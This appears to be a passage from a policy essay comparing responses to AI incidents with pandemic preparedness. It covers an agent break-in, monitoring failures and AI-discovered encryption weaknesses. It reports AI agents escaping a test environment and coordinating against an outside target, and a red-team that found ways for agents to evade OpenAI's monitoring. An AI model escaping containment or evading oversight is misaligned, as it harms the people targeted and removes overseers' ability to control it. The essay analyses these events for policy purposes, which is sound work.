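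OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It was a near miss, as SARS was for coronaviruses, and it weakens the claim that AI warnings are purely theoretical. It showed that many agents could get out of a test environment and work together against an outside target, though not that AI could cause a catastrophe. Five months earlier, international experts had judged a full loss of control to be beyond current systems. The break-in does not contradict that judgement, because people regained control in July.

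METR published its findings the next month. In October, its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described a separate three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own agents. The two testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The same month, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitored every such run for its most capable models. The response was quicker than most in the pandemic record, in which American federal agencies, for example, took about four years to produce a plan for Ebola waste.

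But the company did most of this itself, and it chose how much access to give the testers. The strongest official action was California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a reason to be careful. But a court case can take years, and it does not give any agency the staff or authority to deal with the next break-in. South Korea changed its laws on testing and tracing after its near miss with MERS, and that is a better standard for judging what governments do next.

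A monitoring system built for one generation of AI may not work on the next, whereas a mask bought in 2018 would have worked just as well in 2020. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without the visible reasoning that monitors rely on.

### The rush to replace encryption

The second event went more smoothly. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery of a new and valid weakness in algorithms now in use but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The source became public three days later, when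 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and were withholding the methods.

Officials could act within days because most of the preparation was already done. The US standards agency had started looking for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. In 2025, Britain's cyber agency had set a timetable for organisations to identify by 2028 what they needed to replace, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Each network had an owner who could be told to go faster. The warning came with a remedy, a deadline and somebody responsible, all of which the AI entries in the risk documents lack.

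Planners had prepared for a different cause. In March the US intelligence agencies had described the threat to encryption as a future quantum computer, which no country had yet built, but mathematics done by AI prompted the December call. The mistake did little harm, because the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards. A plan for the wrong scenario can still succeed if its remedy works against several causes. British influenza planners had hoped theirs would, but the influenza drugs they had stockpiled did not work against a coronavirus.

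The case is also unusually easy. The experts agreed that the weakness was real, the companies did not risk losing a product by saying so, and both promised to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Even a false alarm would cost fairly little, since organisations had to replace the old encryption by 2035 anyway. So far the agencies have called on organisations to hurry, but hospitals, councils and small firms with old equipment still have to find the money and staff to make the switch.
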